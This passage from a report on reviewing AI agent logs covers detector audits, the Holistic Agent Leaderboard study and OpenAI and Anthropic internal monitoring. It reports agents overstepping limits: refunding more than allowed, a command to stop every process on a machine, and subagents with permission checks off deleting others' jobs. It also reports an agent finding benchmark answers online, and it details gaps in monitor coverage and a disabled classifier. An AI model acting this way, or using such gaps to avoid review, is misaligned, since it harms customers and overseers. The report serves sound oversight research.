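Reading flagged sessions shows how many alarms are false, but it can't show what the detector missed. For that, reviewers need a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. If they read $n$ of them and find no faults, the highest fault rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

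A clean audit of 300 sessions therefore puts the rate below about 1%. That limit may be good enough for redundant lookups, but it is very weak for serious harm. Among the 979,070 unflagged refund sessions, a rate of 1% would mean almost 9,800 missed faults, and the detector's recall could be as low as 9%. The true number of missed faults in the example is 50, and a random audit of 300 sessions would have only about a 1.5% chance of finding one. A detector that missed far more would often pass the same audit. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean sessions.

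Audits are more informative where missed faults are concentrated. The second-stage judge rejected 19,076 sessions, 95 of them faulty. A random audit of 300 of those sessions would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one faulty session. Reviewers could also sample more heavily from sessions that scored just below the detector's cutoff or used a powerful tool. They can still estimate the overall fault rate if they record how likely each session was to be chosen. They also need to include a few sessions chosen purely at random, because an unknown kind of fault may occur in sessions they would not think to check.

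Planted faults, like those used earlier to test judges, give a more direct estimate of recall. If the detector caught all 300 planted faults of one kind, its recall on that kind would be at least 99%, with 95% confidence. Developers can't use this method to estimate recall on kinds of fault they haven't thought of.

### Log analysis on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares agents on a common set of tests. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. To study the agents' behaviour, the researchers used Docent, a tool that uses a language model, here GPT-5, to answer written questions about large numbers of transcripts. They analysed 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, about one for every ten runs in the full study. The questions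 covered violated instructions, tool failures, self-correction, verification, obstacles in the environment and cheating. The researchers started with simple questions and refined them, usually into decision trees written in plain language.

The most valuable discovery from the analysis was a fault in the test. Some of the worked examples in one customer-service agent's instructions were real test questions. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on these runs and had to exclude them from the results. They could not have found the problem from the scores alone, since leaked questions make an agent look better.

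The same agent also made mistakes that would have been costly in real use, including refunding a customer $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100 and charging the wrong credit card. A web-browsing agent came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, but didn't use them in at least two. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package, so some of the failures may be poor evidence of the model's ability.

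Some of the flags were useless for choosing which runs to read. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, a tool call failed in 98% of the unsuccessful runs and in all of the successful ones. A flag for verification was more informative on some benchmarks than on others. Agents that checked their result succeeded 77% of the time on AssistantBench (web research), compared with 55% for those that didn't. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, the figures were 30% and 27%.

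People then checked samples of the flagged runs:

| Benchmark | What Docent flagged | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Verification | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench (airline service) | Broken instructions | 36 | 0.94 |

These are good results, but they cover three of the 24 sets of questions, and none of the three concerned cheating. Even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision of about 91%. The researchers didn't measure recall, because confirming that a long transcript contains no fault is much harder than confirming a flag. There may be many more shortcuts than they report.

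Such precision would not carry over to rare faults either. Suppose half of all sessions contain a fault, and a detector finds it with 95% recall and 94% precision. The detector must then be wrongly flagging about 6% of the sessions without the fault. If the fault occurred in only one session in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 1.5%.

### How AI developers review their own agents

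OpenAI and Anthropic both apply staged review to the agents their own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, as well as others. Comparing its flags with employee reports is a useful but undemanding check on recall, because employees report only what they notice.

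Reviewing sessions afterwards is too late for some actions. After the split token incident and others like it, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model involved and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it grows and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was permitted to stop on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

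Anthropic checks different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026):

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning from common agent programs | Output only | All |
| Outputs with written reasoning that show signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
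| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read. Checking consequential actions more often is sensible, but it depends on knowing where the danger is. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all came from traffic checked at a rate of 0.2%. If the harm in a session is confined to ten requests and the monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has about a 2% chance of reading at least one of them.

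The search for those incidents shows how much a review depends on which transcripts it includes. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because the AI agent that picked out runs with possible internet access overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The later scan first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those.

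The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the people who designed the search already knew about these four.

Human review can fail too. Anthropic reports that its automatic monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers can easily make this mistake when most of the alarms they see are false. A team can test for it by adding a few known faults to the reviewers' queue.

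### Missing records and private data

No stage of review can examine a session that the software didn't record. The commentary on Anthropic's report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the automatic monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions made the agent start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

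A lack of flags can also mean that the detector is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting disabled both Anthropic's biological-risk classifiers and the record of flags for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 133 million exchanges went through without this check. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Developers could notice such gaps sooner by tracking the number of flags each day or by sending a harmless test case that should always trigger one.

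Wang and colleagues distinguish recording inside the agent's software from recording at its boundaries, such as the gateway through which tool calls pass. Boundary records don't rely on the agent's software, so they could have captured the deletion even though the subagents had no logs of their own. But they usually lack the agent's reasoning, so a developer who needs to know why the agent acted should keep both.

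More complete logs create a privacy problem. The refund agent's sessions contain names, purchases and perhaps bank details, and every judge or person who reads them adds a risk of a leak. Random audits are especially intrusive because most of the sessions they open were fine. Rules and queries intrude less, since a program can count unapproved refunds without showing anyone the conversations. For later stages, software can replace each customer's name with a code that stays the same across sessions, so reviewers can still recognise repeated calls about one person. In Taxi, a whole team shares the same collection of trajectories, which is convenient for engineers but may give too many people access when the trajectories contain customers' data.

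Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect misuse that becomes visible only over many requests. This would improve detection but reduce privacy for customers who have so far had an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps none of their data.

### Faults spread over sessions and agents

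Suppose a thief asks the refund agent to change a customer's bank details on Monday and requests a refund on Wednesday. The earlier rule against combining these actions in one session would not trigger, and a judge who read either session alone could find nothing wrong. Run B's fault can also span sessions. If the customer leaves after the timeout and returns the next day, a new session with no record of the first attempt may issue a second refund.

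Comparing every session with every other is impractical, since a million sessions form about 500 billion pairs. Reviewers have to group sessions by something they share, such as the customer, the order or the account that made the payment. A simple query for orders with more than one refund would then find the double payment without a language model. Anthropic had to look across many requests to catch several real attacks on its customers, in which someone misused a stolen account or key.

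Grouping works only if the logs contain the right identifiers, which Zheng and Yang say are often missing. It can also be hard to tell where a session ends. In their records, requests from the same task could arrive hours or days apart, and a few sessions lasted weeks. If the software closes a session after an hour without requests, it may separate a retry from the failed call before it. If it waits for weeks, the review comes late and the system has to keep many inactive sessions open. Sessions also branch when the agent's software shortens or edits the earlier context. In a sample of 5,951 sessions, about 36% had more than one version of their history, and a reviewer needs the version the agent saw when it acted.

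One agent's actions have a clear order, but two subagents may act at the same time, so there may be no definite answer to whether they followed a rule such as "check_policy before any payment". The developer can require one agent to receive the result of the check before another may pay, and reviewers can then look for that link in the log.

### When categories go out of date

The categories used in review can also become outdated. If a company gives the refund agent a new tool for issuing store credit, simple clustering will put those calls in the nearest existing category, perhaps ordinary refunds, and hide the change. Dar warns that old categories can distort the view of new data in this way. Taxi's decision-model method lets the model answer "none of these", and an increase in those answers would be a good reason to revise the categories.

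Revising the categories makes trends harder to interpret, because an apparent jump in payment retries may come from a broader definition. Taxi versions its categories separately from its data, so a team can re-sort last year's sessions under the new categories before comparing the two years. Detectors and judges can also change, so a team could rerun them on a fixed set of labelled sessions to check for this, in addition to labelling a fresh sample whenever the agent changes.
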